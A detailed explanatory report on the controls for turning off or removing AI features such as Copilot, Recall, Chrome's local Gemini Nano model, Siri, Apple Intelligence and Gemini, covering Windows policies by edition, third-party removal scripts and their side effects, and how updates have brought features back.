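On 16 June the user clicks the Copilot icon by mistake and closes the window at once. This restarts the count and moves the earliest removal date to 14 July. Another accidental click on 10 July would move it to 7 August. Someone who opened the app by accident every three weeks would keep it indefinitely, even with the policy enabled.

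It is unclear whether an automatic start at sign-in also resets the count. Microsoft's page and notice refer to the app being "launched" but don't specify whether a person has to launch it. If automatic starts count, a PC that opens Copilot at every sign-in would never reach 28 days in normal use. An administrator can avoid the problem by turning off Copilot's automatic start before the wait begins. Someone could test this by leaving automatic start on for only one of two otherwise identical PCs, not opening Copilot manually on either, and comparing them after a month.

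The policy is available in the Pro, Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions of Windows 11, from version 25H2 with the April update. It isn't available in the Home edition, but Home users can uninstall the app themselves without waiting.

### One Copilot app in place of two

Four months after introducing a policy for PCs with two Copilot apps, Microsoft began to merge them. The new app, again named Microsoft Copilot, accepts both personal and work accounts. Microsoft said it wanted to make Copilot simpler for customers. itelio's *Microsoft Copilot app*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice, dates the start of testing on selected PCs and Macs to 18 August 2026 and the start of the wider release to mid-September.

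The merger also changed how the app is installed. In Topedia Blog's *How to deploy the new Copilot desktop app to pilot users*, systems engineer Tobias Asböck described a test on a PC that already had Microsoft 365 Copilot from the Microsoft Store. Setting the policies Microsoft required for early access did not change the app. Asböck then uninstalled the Store version and ran the scheduled task for Edge's updater, which installed the new app in the background a few hours later.

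This was one person's test, and Asböck had deliberately asked for the app, so it does not show Copilot returning against a user's wishes. Part of the explanation also came from Anthropic's Claude, which read the updater's logs for Asböck and concluded that Edge's updater did not recognise the Store version as something it should update. But the test does show that Edge's updater can install Copilot, so an administrator who checks only Windows Update and the Microsoft Store could miss the installation.

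An AppLocker rule that blocked the old Copilot app may not block the new one. AppLocker has separate rules for packaged apps, like those from the Store, and for ordinary programs. If the new Copilot is an ordinary program, the rule for the package MICROSOFT.COPILOT would not match it. Microsoft told customers that the "Application ID" would stay the same and that existing policies would continue to work. It probably meant the identifier its sign-in system uses, since the same notice warned that the Recall filter would not carry over. Administrators who depend on an AppLocker rule should test it on a PC with the new app.

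The April policy has a similar problem. It works only if two Copilot apps are installed, so it removes nothing from a PC where one merged app has replaced both. Microsoft's August notices do not mention the policy. The three policies Microsoft listed that month for the merged app control web browsing, updates to the app's components, and whether an agent called Cowork may take actions for the user. None of them removes the app or prevents its installation.

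Administrators can delay the merger with a Registry value named PauseCopilotAppUnificationRollout, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft lets admins pause its unified Copilot rollout*. The setting is meant for organisations that run into trouble partway through the rollout. It stops the new app from spreading to more of an organisation's PCs but does not remove it from those that already have it.

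It is also unclear whether the merged app will reach PCs where someone has removed Copilot. In the early test, administrators had to choose a "Force Installs" setting for PCs without a Copilot app, which suggests that the merger alone would not have added one. Microsoft did not say whether the wider release would work the same way.

### What users' reports of reinstallation can establish

Many complaints about Copilot returning are much less specific than these notices. ChannelNews wrote that some users had seen it come back after major Windows updates, but gave no numbers, Windows versions or package names. Such reports could describe re-provisioning, but they could equally describe the installation of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a new account on the same PC, or a feature flag that restored a button for an app that had never been removed.

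Microsoft has deliberately restored Copilot at least once. In March 2025, a faulty Windows update uninstalled the Copilot app from some PCs, and Microsoft then returned those PCs to their original state. Users who were glad to lose Copilot would have seen the repair as an unwanted reinstallation.

Someone on Microsoft's question-and-answer site reported that Copilot kept installing and uninstalling itself on several devices. The reply, written by an AI system, mainly repeated the conditions of the removal policy. One possible explanation is that another installer kept adding Copilot and the policy kept removing it, since a new copy that nobody opens might meet the policy's conditions. Nothing in the thread confirms this.

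Better evidence is fairly easy to collect. Windows logs the time and package name of packaged-app installations, and Edge's updater keeps its own log. A user who records the exact package name before removing an assistant can later check whether the same package returned or a different one arrived. The installation time also helps show whether a feature update, Office or Edge was responsible. The remedy depends on these details, because an AppLocker rule for one package does not block another, and no such rule would affect a feature flag.

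### Browser models that download again

Browsers can restore AI files without installing any app. Chrome can download Gemini Nano, a small Google language model that runs on the computer, for features such as scam detection and writing help. The files take up several gigabytes in a folder named OptGuideOnDeviceModel. Edge can also download a local model, from Microsoft's Phi family.

Users who find such a folder often delete it to free the space. Deleting the files changes no setting, and Chrome treats them as a download it still has to make, so it can fetch the model again after a restart or when a feature needs it. Chrome also removes the model when free disk space runs low, and can download it again once there is enough room.

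The lasting fix is to block the model's download. Recent versions of Chrome have a switch for on-device AI in Settings, under System, that removes the model and keeps it from returning. Administrators can block the download in Chrome or Edge by setting the GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings policy to 1. The download is allowed if the policy is set to 0 or left unset. Each browser reads its own copy of the policy, so setting it for Chrome has no effect on Edge.

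A broader policy, ComponentUpdatesEnabled, can also stop these downloads by turning off updates to most of a browser's components. The new Copilot app is built on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome and Edge, and has a policy with the same name. In its Copilot documentation, Microsoft advises against disabling component updates because this can delay security fixes. Microsoft also exempts some components from the policy. The narrower policy is the better choice for someone who only wants to keep a model off the disk.

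The user should first set the switch or policy and restart the browser, and only then delete any model files that remain. Checking the folder again a few days later and after the next browser update will show whether the setting worked. The setting applies only to the local model, so AI features that run on Google's or Microsoft's servers can continue to work.

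## What can a Windows user switch off, and what breaks when they force it?

Windows 11 has no single switch for its AI features. Some have a setting that anyone can change, some can be controlled only through a policy, and a few have no official control. The available controls depend largely on the edition of Windows. Most consumer PCs come with Home or Pro. Pro adds the Group Policy editor, a program for setting policies on one PC. Organisations often use Enterprise or Education, where Microsoft supports the most policies.

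### Controls on every edition

Recall, which saves screen snapshots, has the most thorough off-switch. It is an optional Windows feature, so a user can clear its box under "Turn Windows features on or off" and restart the PC. According to Pureinfotech's *Completely uninstall Recall feature on Windows 11 (3 ways)*, Microsoft has confirmed that this removes Recall entirely, including its AI components. Windows also deletes the saved snapshots. An administrator can still restore Recall by ticking the box again.

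Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one*, from August 2026, lists several smaller controls that work on Home, besides uninstalling the Copilot app:

- A page named "Text and image generation", under Privacy & security, shows which apps have recently used the PC's local AI models. The user can block each app.
- Notepad has a setting that turns off its AI features.
- The Copilot key on newer keyboards can open a different app.

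Blocking an app on the "Text and image generation" page stops it from using the models but leaves them on the disk. Until summer 2026, Microsoft gave users no way to remove them. Microsoft's consumer page describes four AI components on a Copilot+ PC, but Notebookcheck found nine in Microsoft's list of component updates. The extra five include Content Extraction, Image Search and Semantic Analysis, which, judging by their names, are the most likely to read a user's own files.

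Microsoft's *July 28, 2026—KB5101684 (OS Builds 26200.8973 and 26100.8973) Preview* (2026) lets users remove one of the nine, the image generation component, from Copilot+ PCs that have it. The same update installed new versions of four other AI components. The August security update extended the removal option to all such PCs on versions 24H2 and 25H2.

Notebookcheck found no statement from Microsoft on whether a later AI update can reinstall a removed component. This could happen, because Microsoft updates these components separately from the rest of Windows. A user who removes one should check the list again after the next few updates.

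Users may also become able to remove Phi Silica, a small language model that several Windows features share. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* describes a new settings page that shows each model's publisher, version and size, with an Uninstall button for Phi Silica. Notebookcheck still described Phi Silica as permanent in August, so the button may have been limited to test versions.

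### Windows AI policies by edition

The remaining controls are policies. The table is based on the 24 April 2026 version of Microsoft's reference page for Windows AI policies, published five months before the release of Windows 11 version 26H2. "Organisation editions" means Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise (an edition for specialised devices). The last column uses the levels of off defined earlier.

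| Control | Policy and the value for "off" | Supported editions | Default | Level of off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings agent | DisableSettingsAgent = 1 | Organisation editions | On | Disabled |
| Agent connectors | DisableAgentConnectors = 2 | Organisation editions | User decides | Disabled |
| Remote agent connectors | DisableRemoteAgentConnectors = 2 | Organisation editions | User decides | Disabled |
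| Agent workspaces | DisableAgentWorkspaces = 2 | Organisation editions | User decides | Disabled |
| Recall | AllowRecallEnablement = 0 | Pro and organisation editions | Off on PCs that an organisation manages | Removed; users cannot turn it back on while the policy applies; snapshots on the PC erased |
| Recall snapshots | DisableAIDataAnalysis = 1 | Pro and organisation editions | Off on PCs that an organisation manages | Disabled; snapshots on the PC erased |
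| Click to Do | DisableClickToDo = 1 | Pro and organisation editions | On | Disabled |

Windows Home supports none of these policies. Pro supports those for Recall and Click to Do, a feature that takes a screenshot when the user opens it and suggests actions for what is on the screen. Pro also supports three policies for AI features in Paint and the one that removes an unused copy of the Copilot app, although Notebookcheck reported that Pro does not support that last policy. Only organisation editions support the policies that govern agents.

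Microsoft's reference page is not fully reliable about which versions of Windows support each policy. It lists the policies for the Settings agent, connectors, workspaces and Click to Do as available only in Insider builds, the test versions of Windows. Microsoft also marked the Settings agent policy "Windows Insiders only" in a list for administrators who use Intune, its device-management service. But on 23 October 2025 it updated that list to say that the settings once limited to Insiders were now generally available. Six months later, the reference page still listed the Settings agent policy as Insider-only.

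Some AI features have no policy to turn them off in any edition of Windows. Notebookcheck found no policy for the AI tools in the Photos app and no switch for Semantic Analysis. Disabling the Settings agent does not stop semantic search, which finds settings by meaning as well as by exact words.

### Recall's policy and the connector policy

The AllowRecallEnablement policy does what most people would expect an off-switch to do. When an administrator sets it to 0, Windows removes Recall's files, deletes any snapshots on the PC and completes the removal with a restart. Administrators also cannot use the policies to start saving snapshots for an employee, because each user has to opt in.

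DisableAgentConnectors is much easier to get wrong. Setting it to 0 leaves the choice to the user, 1 forces connectors on, and 2 forces them off. The policies on the same page for the Settings agent, Click to Do and the AI features in Paint use 1 to disable the feature. Given this policy's name, an administrator could easily set it to 1 as well and force connectors on across a whole organisation. The policies for remote connectors and agent workspaces use the same three values as DisableAgentConnectors.

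A related policy, AgentConnectorMinimumPolicy, sets the conditions under which connectors run. In this policy, 1 means "Restricted" and 2 means "Bypass", so 2 appears to be the loosest setting, even though it turns connectors off in the other policy.

Microsoft's page is inconsistent about a smaller policy, DisableRecallDataProviders, which controls whether other apps can add details such as meeting attendees to Recall's snapshots. According to the description, enabling the policy lets users receive these details, but according to the list of values, setting it to 1 turns the providers off. Administrators should therefore test such a policy on one PC before applying it to hundreds.

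### The dispute over the Settings agent in version 26H2

Microsoft began releasing Windows 11 version 26H2 on 29 September 2026 (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft Starts Rolling Out Windows 11 Version 26H2*). PCs on the two previous versions received it as a small enablement package. The package itself changed little, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 26H2 new features, changes, details (thus far)*.

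Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA* ("Microsoft promised a Windows 11 with less AI"), reported that only Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise users could turn off the Settings agent or fully block connectors, and that Pro users could not disable the agent even by editing the Registry. The Japanese software blog ソフトアンテナ reported the same a day later in *Windows 11のAI機能、Home/Proではどこまでオフにできる？* ("How far can Windows 11's AI features be turned off in Home/Pro?"). Both relied on one article by the news site Neowin, so they count as a single source.

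Microsoft documents the Settings agent from version 24H2 onwards, so skipping 26H2 would not have avoided it. The agent works only on Copilot+ PCs, so most Windows users don't have it to turn off. It uses a small local model named Settings Mu to match a question to a setting, and it changes the setting only if the user asks. If the model's confidence in a match is low, Windows shows ordinary search results.

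Connectors matter more because an agent can use them to read, create and change files. Miranda adds that the agent first needs the user's explicit permission. Home and Pro users can therefore refuse each request, and they can leave the switch for experimental agentic features off. Without the policy, though, they cannot lock those choices, and someone else with administrator rights on the PC could turn the features on.

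#### Does the Registry edit work on Pro?

Brink's tutorial *Enable or Disable Settings Search Agent in Windows 11* contradicts the claim about the Registry. It provides a file that sets DisableSettingsAgent to 1 under the Registry key for Windows AI policies, and Brink writes that all editions can use the file. Screenshots show Settings with and without the agent, but Brink doesn't say which edition they come from.

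Both accounts could be partly right. Windows lets an administrator write almost any value to the Registry on any edition, so the edit will appear to succeed. It has an effect only if the feature reads the value and acts on it, and some Windows features ignore a policy on editions that do not support it. The result may also have changed since Brink wrote the instructions, which describe builds from 2025.

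Microsoft's documentation fits Neowin's account better because it excludes Pro from this policy. Notebookcheck reports that Microsoft generates its lists of supported editions automatically from Windows definition files. Notebookcheck found nothing from Microsoft on whether Windows Home applies such Registry values, but wrote that they often work in practice. None of these sources shows a test of this value on a named edition and build.

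Such a test would take less than an hour and needs a Copilot+ PC running Windows 11 Pro, with the agent already answering questions. The tester sets the Registry value, restarts, and types the same question into Settings. If the agent still answers, the tester can use a product key to switch the PC to Enterprise without reinstalling Windows, then ask again. If the agent answers on Pro but is missing on Enterprise, that would confirm Neowin's claim for that build. Until someone publishes such a result, Pro users who make the edit should check whether the agent is gone.

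### What the RemoveWindowsAI script changes

Some users run scripts to remove what Windows' own controls leave behind. The best documented is zoicware's RemoveWindowsAI, mentioned earlier, whose stated aim is to remove every AI feature from Windows. Some of its changes are much riskier than others.

The mildest changes are Registry settings. According to zoicware, these turn off Copilot in Edge and Office, AI features in Paint and Photos, the collection of typing data, and AI in Settings search, among other things. The list also includes Voice Access, which lets people control a PC by speaking. Some people with disabilities depend on it and may not expect a script for removing AI to turn it off.

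The script also changes how Windows installs and repairs itself. It removes protected AI packages, some of them from Windows' component store of system files, and installs a custom update package to keep them from returning. This is an unofficial way to reach "barred from return", and it depends on Microsoft not changing how those packages work.

The script can also hide the "AI Components" page in Settings, where Pureinfotech found the new list of models and the Uninstall button. A user who hides this page loses the easiest way to see whether a component has come back.

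Users can fully reverse the script's changes only if they turned on its backup mode beforehand. The standard command downloads the current version of the script and immediately runs it with administrator rights, so users have to trust whatever the file contains that day. Some antivirus programs block the script. zoicware calls these warnings false positives and tells users to temporarily turn the antivirus off or exclude the script, but also recommends that anyone unsure try it in a virtual machine first.

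### How an old cleanup task damaged File Explorer

On 5 October 2026, ソフトアンテナ reported in *便利ツールの落とし穴* ("The pitfalls of a handy tool") that RemoveWindowsAI had damaged the Windows interface on PCs with an old installation of the tool. After Windows 11 version 25H2 was updated from build 26200.9457 to build 26200.9550, File Explorer reverted to roughly its Windows 10 appearance.

The likely cause was the script's scheduled cleanup task, RemoveAI-UpdateCleanupChecker, which runs a second script stored on the PC after each update. zoicware keeps revising the main script online, but the stored copy stays as it was when the user installed it. When Windows changed, the task applied its old removal rules to the new files and apparently removed or disabled something the newer File Explorer needed.

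The user who reported the fault got File Explorer's current interface back after disabling the task, changing the Registry override for one Windows feature flag, restarting, and then installing update KB5124010 with the task still off. It is hard to tell which of these steps mattered. For anyone copying the fix, it makes sense to disable the task first, since it would otherwise run again after the next update.

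ソフトアンテナ took the story from Neowin, and the details of the repair come from one person. The number of affected PCs and the exact faulty rule are unknown. The explanation is plausible, though, and it would apply to any tool that reapplies a fixed list of deletions after every update. ソフトアンテナ advises against using the script on PCs that need to be stable.

People who ran the script once and forgot about it are most at risk, because nothing reminds them that the task exists. They can disable it in Task Scheduler, which stops the old rules from running on new versions of Windows but does not restore what the script has already removed.

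### A Copilot block that turns off Secure DNS

Edge has policies that hide Copilot, and a home user can apply them by editing the Registry. According to Notebookcheck, the policies don't remove the assistant's code.

Once someone sets a policy for the whole computer, Edge, like Chrome, runs as a browser managed by an organisation. By default, a managed browser turns off Secure DNS, which encrypts the lookups that convert a website's name into a network address. This default suits companies, which often filter or log those lookups on their own networks. But a home user who sets such a policy to block Copilot for privacy can lose the privacy protection that Secure DNS provides.

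Setting another Edge policy, DnsOverHttpsMode, to "automatic" or "secure" fixes this. Removing all the Edge policies also works but brings Copilot back. RemoveWindowsAI also turns off Copilot in Edge through the Registry, so its users should check the Secure DNS setting afterwards. If Edge displays a message that it is managed on a PC that belongs to no organisation, the most likely reason is a script or a copied Registry file.

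### Why removing one part can break another

Windows' AI features share components. Microsoft says that several Windows features use the Phi Silica model and that other developers' apps can call it through a standard interface. The image components also work together, with one separating an object from its background and another removing the object and filling the gap. Deleting one of these models can therefore disable features that seem unrelated to it, including features in other companies' apps.

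Removing a component may also leave behind the buttons that open it. Notebookcheck reports that, according to Microsoft, users can turn off Click to Do but not remove it because the remaining menu items would produce an error. With an official off-switch, Windows can hide those items at the same time.

The visible parts of Windows also depend on shared packages. Microsoft's *KB5072911* (2025) describes a fault, caused by certain Windows updates and unrelated to AI or removal scripts, that could disrupt File Explorer, the Start menu, Settings, the taskbar and Windows Search. All of them use XAML, Microsoft's system for drawing windows and buttons, and administrators can work around the fault by registering the missing XAML packages by hand. The fault mainly affected a limited number of company PCs, but it shows how one missing package can disrupt most of what a user sees.

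A forced removal that works at first can still cause trouble months later, when Windows updates. Windows installs a monthly update by replacing parts of the component store, and the process relies on the earlier versions being there. If a script has deleted some of them, the update may put them back, fail, or leave a mixture of old and new files.

### Is the dependency necessary?

Microsoft's main argument for building agents into Windows, made at its Ignite conference in 2025, is that connecting agents to a PC "requires OS-level integration for security, consent and control". If every agent used its own method to reach files, the user would have to manage each one separately, and an administrator would have no single place to block or log them. This is a good argument for a shared permission system, but it does not explain why a user should be unable to turn that system off.

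Keeping the components installed also has a practical advantage, because Microsoft can fix and test them as a set. If users could remove any of the nine AI components separately, there would be 512 (2<sup>9</sup>) possible combinations, before counting different versions and processors. Support staff would have to work out which one a caller had. RemoveWindowsAI's trouble with File Explorer is an example of what can happen in a combination that nobody tested.

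Critics can reply that Microsoft chose how to divide Windows into parts. For example, by Notebookcheck's reading of the update list, Microsoft made the image generation component a separate package on 28 July 2026, the same day that users became able to remove it. Microsoft also made Recall an optional feature that users can delete. Some models may be harder to separate because more features use them, but Microsoft can change what it treats as "part of Windows".

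An off-switch also doesn't have to remove anything, because a PC can keep a component and receive its security fixes without ever running it. Pureinfotech's *How Microsoft should implement AI on Windows 11 in 2026* calls for a master switch that disables every AI feature at once, and for explicit consent before Windows installs or activates one. Microsoft would have to decide what counts as AI, and semantic search and voice control would be hard to classify. But this kind of switch would leave the shared files in place and avoid most of the damage that scripts can do.

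The case for integration is weakest on editions. Microsoft already supports turning off the Settings agent and connectors on Enterprise, so that configuration presumably works. Pro shares most of its code with Enterprise, so extending the two policies to Pro would create few new combinations to test. The reason for the limit is more likely commercial, since better management tools are part of what Microsoft sells with its organisation editions.

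### Policy-based removal of preinstalled apps

Organisations can now remove apps from their PCs with a supported policy instead of scripts. Microsoft's *Dynamically remove apps from managed Windows 11 devices* dates the policy, "Remove default Microsoft Store packages from the system", to October 2025. At first, administrators could use it to remove only preinstalled apps on Microsoft's list.

In 2026 Microsoft let administrators add other apps to the list, first for Insiders on 13 March and then on Enterprise and Education PCs with the preview update of 30 April. According to *KB5083631 Windows 11 Cumulative Update Preview build 26100.8328 (24H2) and 26200.8328 (25H2)*, the administrator enters an app's package family name, which combines the package's name with a code for its publisher. For example, the package family name for Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft.MicrosoftOfficeHub_8wekyb3d8bbwe.

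When Microsoft introduced the list in *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.8068 (Dev Channel)* (2026), it was missing from Intune's ordinary settings menu, and Microsoft told administrators to test it with Group Policy. The April release also accepted a custom Intune setting. In October 2026 Microsoft extended the policy to computers that several people use at once, such as shared virtual desktops, according to a notice reproduced in *Policy-based app removal now supports multi-session environments in Windows 11*.

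This policy has none of the conditions that limit the separate policy for removing the Copilot app. It uses Windows' normal method of uninstalling apps, and Microsoft can account for it when testing updates. For organisations whose edition of Windows supports it, this makes it much safer than RemoveWindowsAI.

However, the policy covers less because it removes only packaged apps. It cannot remove the local models, the Windows AI Fabric Service or Copilot's button in Edge, and it may also miss the merged Copilot app if that app is an ordinary program. Home and Pro users cannot use the policy, but they can uninstall many of the same apps by hand, one account at a time.

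## How far can assistants on phones and Macs be turned off?

iPhone owners cannot run a removal script or delete Apple's system files, so they depend on the switches Apple provides. Mac owners have slightly more freedom, and Android owners can disable or uninstall some of the apps involved. On all three systems, turning off the assistant does not necessarily turn off the AI features around it.

### Siri's own switch

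Users can still turn off Siri in iOS 27 by opening Settings, tapping Siri, tapping "Turn Off Siri" and confirming, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Anyone who has tried Siri AI can instead return to the older assistant by choosing "Use Siri Classic".

Siri AI is optional. According to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, a prompt after the update lets iPhone owners choose whether to enable it. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later and works only in English so far. It isn't available on iPhones in the European Union. Apple blames the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026).

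The choice of assistant affects where requests go. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (26 October 2026 version) says that Siri AI may send a request to Private Cloud Compute servers. Siri Classic does not use those servers and works on the device "whenever possible", but it still sends some requests, such as web searches, to Apple.

This partly answers Dormann's question about which assistant is less of an AI. Dormann's Screen Time screenshot shows a page for the *allowed* Siri version, so the setting probably limits which assistant the phone may use. That would explain why choosing Siri Classic there did not change the feature settings below it.

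Apple lists many related controls separately from "Turn Off Siri". The main ones on an iPhone are:

| Control | Where in Settings | What the user can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation | General > Keyboard | Typing by voice |
| Siri Suggestions | Siri > Suggestions | Suggestions while sharing, searching or listening |
| Excluded Apps | Siri > Excluded Apps | Siri's actions in a chosen app and its use of that app's data |
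| App clips (small parts of apps that run without installation) | Siri > App Clips | Siri's learning from them |
| Location | Privacy & Security > Location Services, in two places | Use of location by Siri and by Suggestions |
| iCloud sync | The user's name > iCloud | Copying of Siri's personalisation between devices |
| Help Apple Improve Search | Search | Apple's storage of search queries to improve its services |

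Suggestions deserve the most attention because they draw on browsing history, emails, messages, images and contacts. Apple says this happens on the device and that it does not store the suggestions on its servers. But it doesn't say whether turning off Siri also turns off Suggestions, so a user who wants both off should check each setting.

Apple is also unclear about what the switch deletes. It first says that the device deletes its stored transcripts if the user turns off both Siri and Dictation. In the next paragraph, it tells users to delete their Siri and Dictation transcripts by tapping "Turn Off Siri", without saying that Dictation has to be off too. Neither step deletes the request data Apple holds, such as the type of request and whether it succeeded, which Apple may keep for up to two years under a random identifier.

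### Apple Intelligence without a master switch

Apple Intelligence had a master switch until iOS 27 and macOS 27. Manual do Usuário compared the Settings screens in June 2026 and found the switch in iOS 26 but not in the first test version of iOS 27 (*Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27*). Dormann reported that it was still missing from the finished version.

Turning off Siri may not turn off Apple Intelligence. In *Mandatory Apple Intelligence*, Tsai (2026) first thought that Apple had merged the two switches, but later doubted it. Apple's introduction to Apple Intelligence in the iOS 27 guide describes it as "integrated across your apps" and gives no instructions for turning it off.

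Only restrictions on individual features remain. To block writing help, for example, Dormann had to open Screen Time, turn on Content & Privacy Restrictions, tap Siri and set Writing Assistance to "Don't Allow". Apple already described using Screen Time to block Writing Tools, image creation and ChatGPT in its instructions for earlier versions, but before iOS 27 a user who wanted everything off could use the master switch instead.

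Home users can lock Screen Time's settings with a passcode, so someone setting up a phone for a relative can block a feature in a way that the relative can't easily undo. Screen Time doesn't help with AI features missing from its list, and Dormann did not know whether other Apple Intelligence settings existed elsewhere.

John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, argued that asking for a systemwide switch was like asking for one to turn off Spotlight, Apple's search feature. The comparison supports Apple's view that the AI features are now an ordinary part of the system. Tsai replied that users can turn off Spotlight, including nearly all of its indexing, and that this is a good thing. Tsai's argument is stronger, because a feature can be part of the system and still have a switch.

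### Whether the local models are deleted

Before iOS 27, turning off the master switch was also supposed to remove the models, as UW–Madison told its users. But when CNET's Jeff Carlson turned Apple Intelligence off, its files still appeared in the iPhone's storage list. iOS started to clear them only when he filled up the phone, and the total fell from 5.89 GB to 2.87 GB.

So the switch had marked the files as disposable without necessarily deleting them immediately. That is nearly as good as deleting them for a user who only wants room for photos, but it is not enough for an organisation whose rules forbid AI models on its computers, because some of the files were still there at the end of Carlson's test.

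iOS 27 and macOS 27 have no master switch, and Apple's guides give no equivalent step for removing the models. Blocking writing help in Screen Time may leave its model on the disk, particularly if other features share it. Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, wrote in October 2026 that the files can take up a dozen gigabytes or more on a Mac. He added that some institutions with rules against AI were refusing to allow macOS 27, which also prevented them from buying new Macs that cannot run older versions.

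Mac owners have an unofficial alternative. RemoveMacAI, a tool by the developer Om Lahore, works in three steps, according to the description that Tsai quotes:

1. It installs a configuration profile, a file of enforced settings, that applies Apple's own restrictions on Apple Intelligence and sets the options that have no restriction.
2. It asks Apple's asset service, the part of macOS that manages such downloads, to remove the models.
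3. It redirects each removed model's download address to a closed port on the same Mac, so that any later download fails.

Lahore says that users can reverse all of this. The tool doesn't edit files in the protected system folder or turn off System Integrity Protection, which keeps software from altering macOS. It is therefore less invasive than RemoveWindowsAI, which deletes protected packages. But it blocks models one by one, so a model that Apple introduces under a new name could probably still be installed. The Eclectic Light Company (2026) reported that Macs have already had one update since the first release, to version 27.2 on 26 October. Users would therefore need to check the storage list again after each update.

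### What managed devices add

Organisations control their iPhones and Macs with the same kind of configuration profile, which employees normally cannot remove. Apple's product manager says in *Apple Intelligence Management* that administrators can turn off individual AI features and restrict access to whole apps. Apple planned to add more controls, for Siri AI and for Visual Intelligence (which identifies things in the camera's view or on the screen), in later test versions.

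Employees can't turn a feature back on once these restrictions block it. But the restrictions work feature by feature, so an administrator has to add one whenever Apple adds a feature the organisation doesn't want. RemoveMacAI's description suggests that Apple's list of restrictions has gaps, since the tool has to force some settings that no restriction covers.

### The updates that turned Apple Intelligence back on

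Apple Intelligence was originally opt-in. MacStories' *iOS and iPadOS 18.3 Tweak Apple Intelligence and Add a Few Features* reported that Apple turned it on by default from version 18.3, released in January 2025. Over the next two months, people who had turned it off found that updates had turned it on again.

The first reports of updates turning Apple Intelligence back on followed iOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1 in February. heise online's *iOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1* described this happening on its editors' devices, which also downloaded the language models. Not every device was affected. MacDailyNews' *Apple's latest OS updates re-enable Apple Intelligence on some devices* (2025) quotes a test by the news site MacRumors on four devices with the feature turned off. After the update, it was on again on a Mac mini but still off on two iPhones and an iPad. The developer Jeff Johnson, quoted in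 TechRadar's *Did you turn off Apple Intelligence?*, updated two Macs and found that the feature stayed off on a Mac mini but came back on on a MacBook Pro.

MacRumors noticed that, of the four devices, only the Mac mini had displayed a welcome screen for Apple Intelligence after the update. The screen lacked the usual "Set Up Later" option. The same thing happened in March with iOS 18.3.2. MacTrast's *iOS 18.3.2 Toggles Apple Intelligence Back On If You Turned It Off* reports that users could only tap "Continue", which enabled the feature.

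The welcome screen is the best available explanation for the re-enabling, since it accounts for the difference between devices on the same version, but it does not show whether Apple intended the result. TechRadar assumed a bug, while MacRumors, quoted in Birchtree's *OS updates should respect my settings*, called it "a decision" by Apple. Apple does not seem to have explained it publicly. A mistake is harder to believe the second time, but one month may have been too short for Apple to find and fix the fault.

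Apple had a related problem earlier, when a bug opted some users back in to sharing their Siri recordings, as Tsai noted in February 2022. The 2025 cases were easy to reverse, because users could turn the master switch off again in Settings. With iOS 27, people in Dormann's position have to find and block the features individually.

### What people failed to switch off before Apple Intelligence

Users had difficulty with Apple's settings well before this. *Privacy of Default Apps in Apple's Mobile Ecosystem* (Bourdoucen and Lindqvist, 2024) studied eight built-in Apple apps and features: Safari, Siri, Family Sharing, iMessage, FaceTime, Location Services, Find My and Touch ID.

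In the first part, the researchers compared Apple's instructions with the settings they found on an iPhone and a MacBook, resetting both repeatedly to try different choices during setup. They began in 2020 with iOS 14 and macOS 10.15, and the problems remained when they repeated the work at the end of 2022 with iOS 16 and macOS 13. Siri had more than nine relevant settings, and Apple's instructions left out several, including those for location and request history. A user who chose "Set Up Later in Settings" would see Siri listed as off, but it kept learning from other apps to make suggestions.

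In the second part, the researchers remotely interviewed 15 people who owned both an iPhone and a Mac. They asked participants to turn off certain features on their own devices while describing what they were doing, and let them use any help they liked. None of the 15 knew how to stop data sharing in Safari, Siri, Location Services, iMessage, FaceTime or Family Sharing. Many thought that turning off "Hey Siri", which only stops the device from responding to those words, disabled Siri completely. Participants usually gave up after one or two attempts without knowing whether they had succeeded. For help, they searched online or asked Siri, but did not use Apple's official documentation.

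Fifteen participants are too few to estimate how many of Apple's customers would fail, and more than half were under 30. The researchers also set a high standard, because participants had to find every relevant setting to stop the sharing completely. They did not measure what the devices sent, which separate studies of phone traffic examine. Their strongest result is the mismatch between instructions and settings, which does not depend on sample size.

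Apple has since improved the instructions. Its October 2026 text covers the Siri settings that Bourdoucen and Lindqvist found missing, including location, app integration and the deletion of stored requests. iOS 27 also has a single button labelled "Turn Off Siri". But the controls are still spread over at least six parts of Settings, and Apple Intelligence has added a second group of features that the button may not affect. Finding out whether people do any better with iOS 27 would take a new study.

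### Gemini, the Google app and the components below them

Android users can turn off Google's assistant to three degrees. The easiest change, which does the least, is to choose a different digital assistant, or none, in the settings for default apps. This changes what opens when the user holds down a button or swipes from a corner of the screen, but Gemini stays installed and signed in, and the user can still open it from its icon.

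The next step is to disable the Gemini app, or uninstall it if the phone allows that. The app stops running, but Gemini is also available elsewhere. In its instructions for using WhatsApp with Gemini, Google distinguishes the mobile app from Gemini in Google Messages and from the Gemini website, and disabling the app does not affect the website. Some users also disable the Google app, which Gemini has relied on for some functions. The Google app also provides the search box and news feed on many phones, so searching from the home screen may stop working too.

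On phones that can run Gemini Nano, the local model that Chrome also uses, a system component named AICore downloads the model and runs it for other apps. AICore is a separate package, so it stays in place when a user disables the Gemini app, and other apps can continue to use it. Only some phones let users disable it in Settings, and even when disabled, its original version stays on the system partition, as with other Android system apps. Disabling it may also break features that have no visible connection to Gemini, such as text suggestions or a recorder's summaries.

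### Google's notice of July 2025

In June 2025 Google told some Android users by email that, from 7 July, Gemini would "help you use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp, and Utilities on your phone", whether their Gemini Apps Activity setting was on or off. That setting controls whether Google saves their conversations, and these users thought they had already limited Gemini with it.

Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025) reported that the wording left people unsure whether Gemini would access these apps after they opted out. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini under fire for major privacy change* noted that the email mentioned a way to turn the features off but did not explain where to find it.

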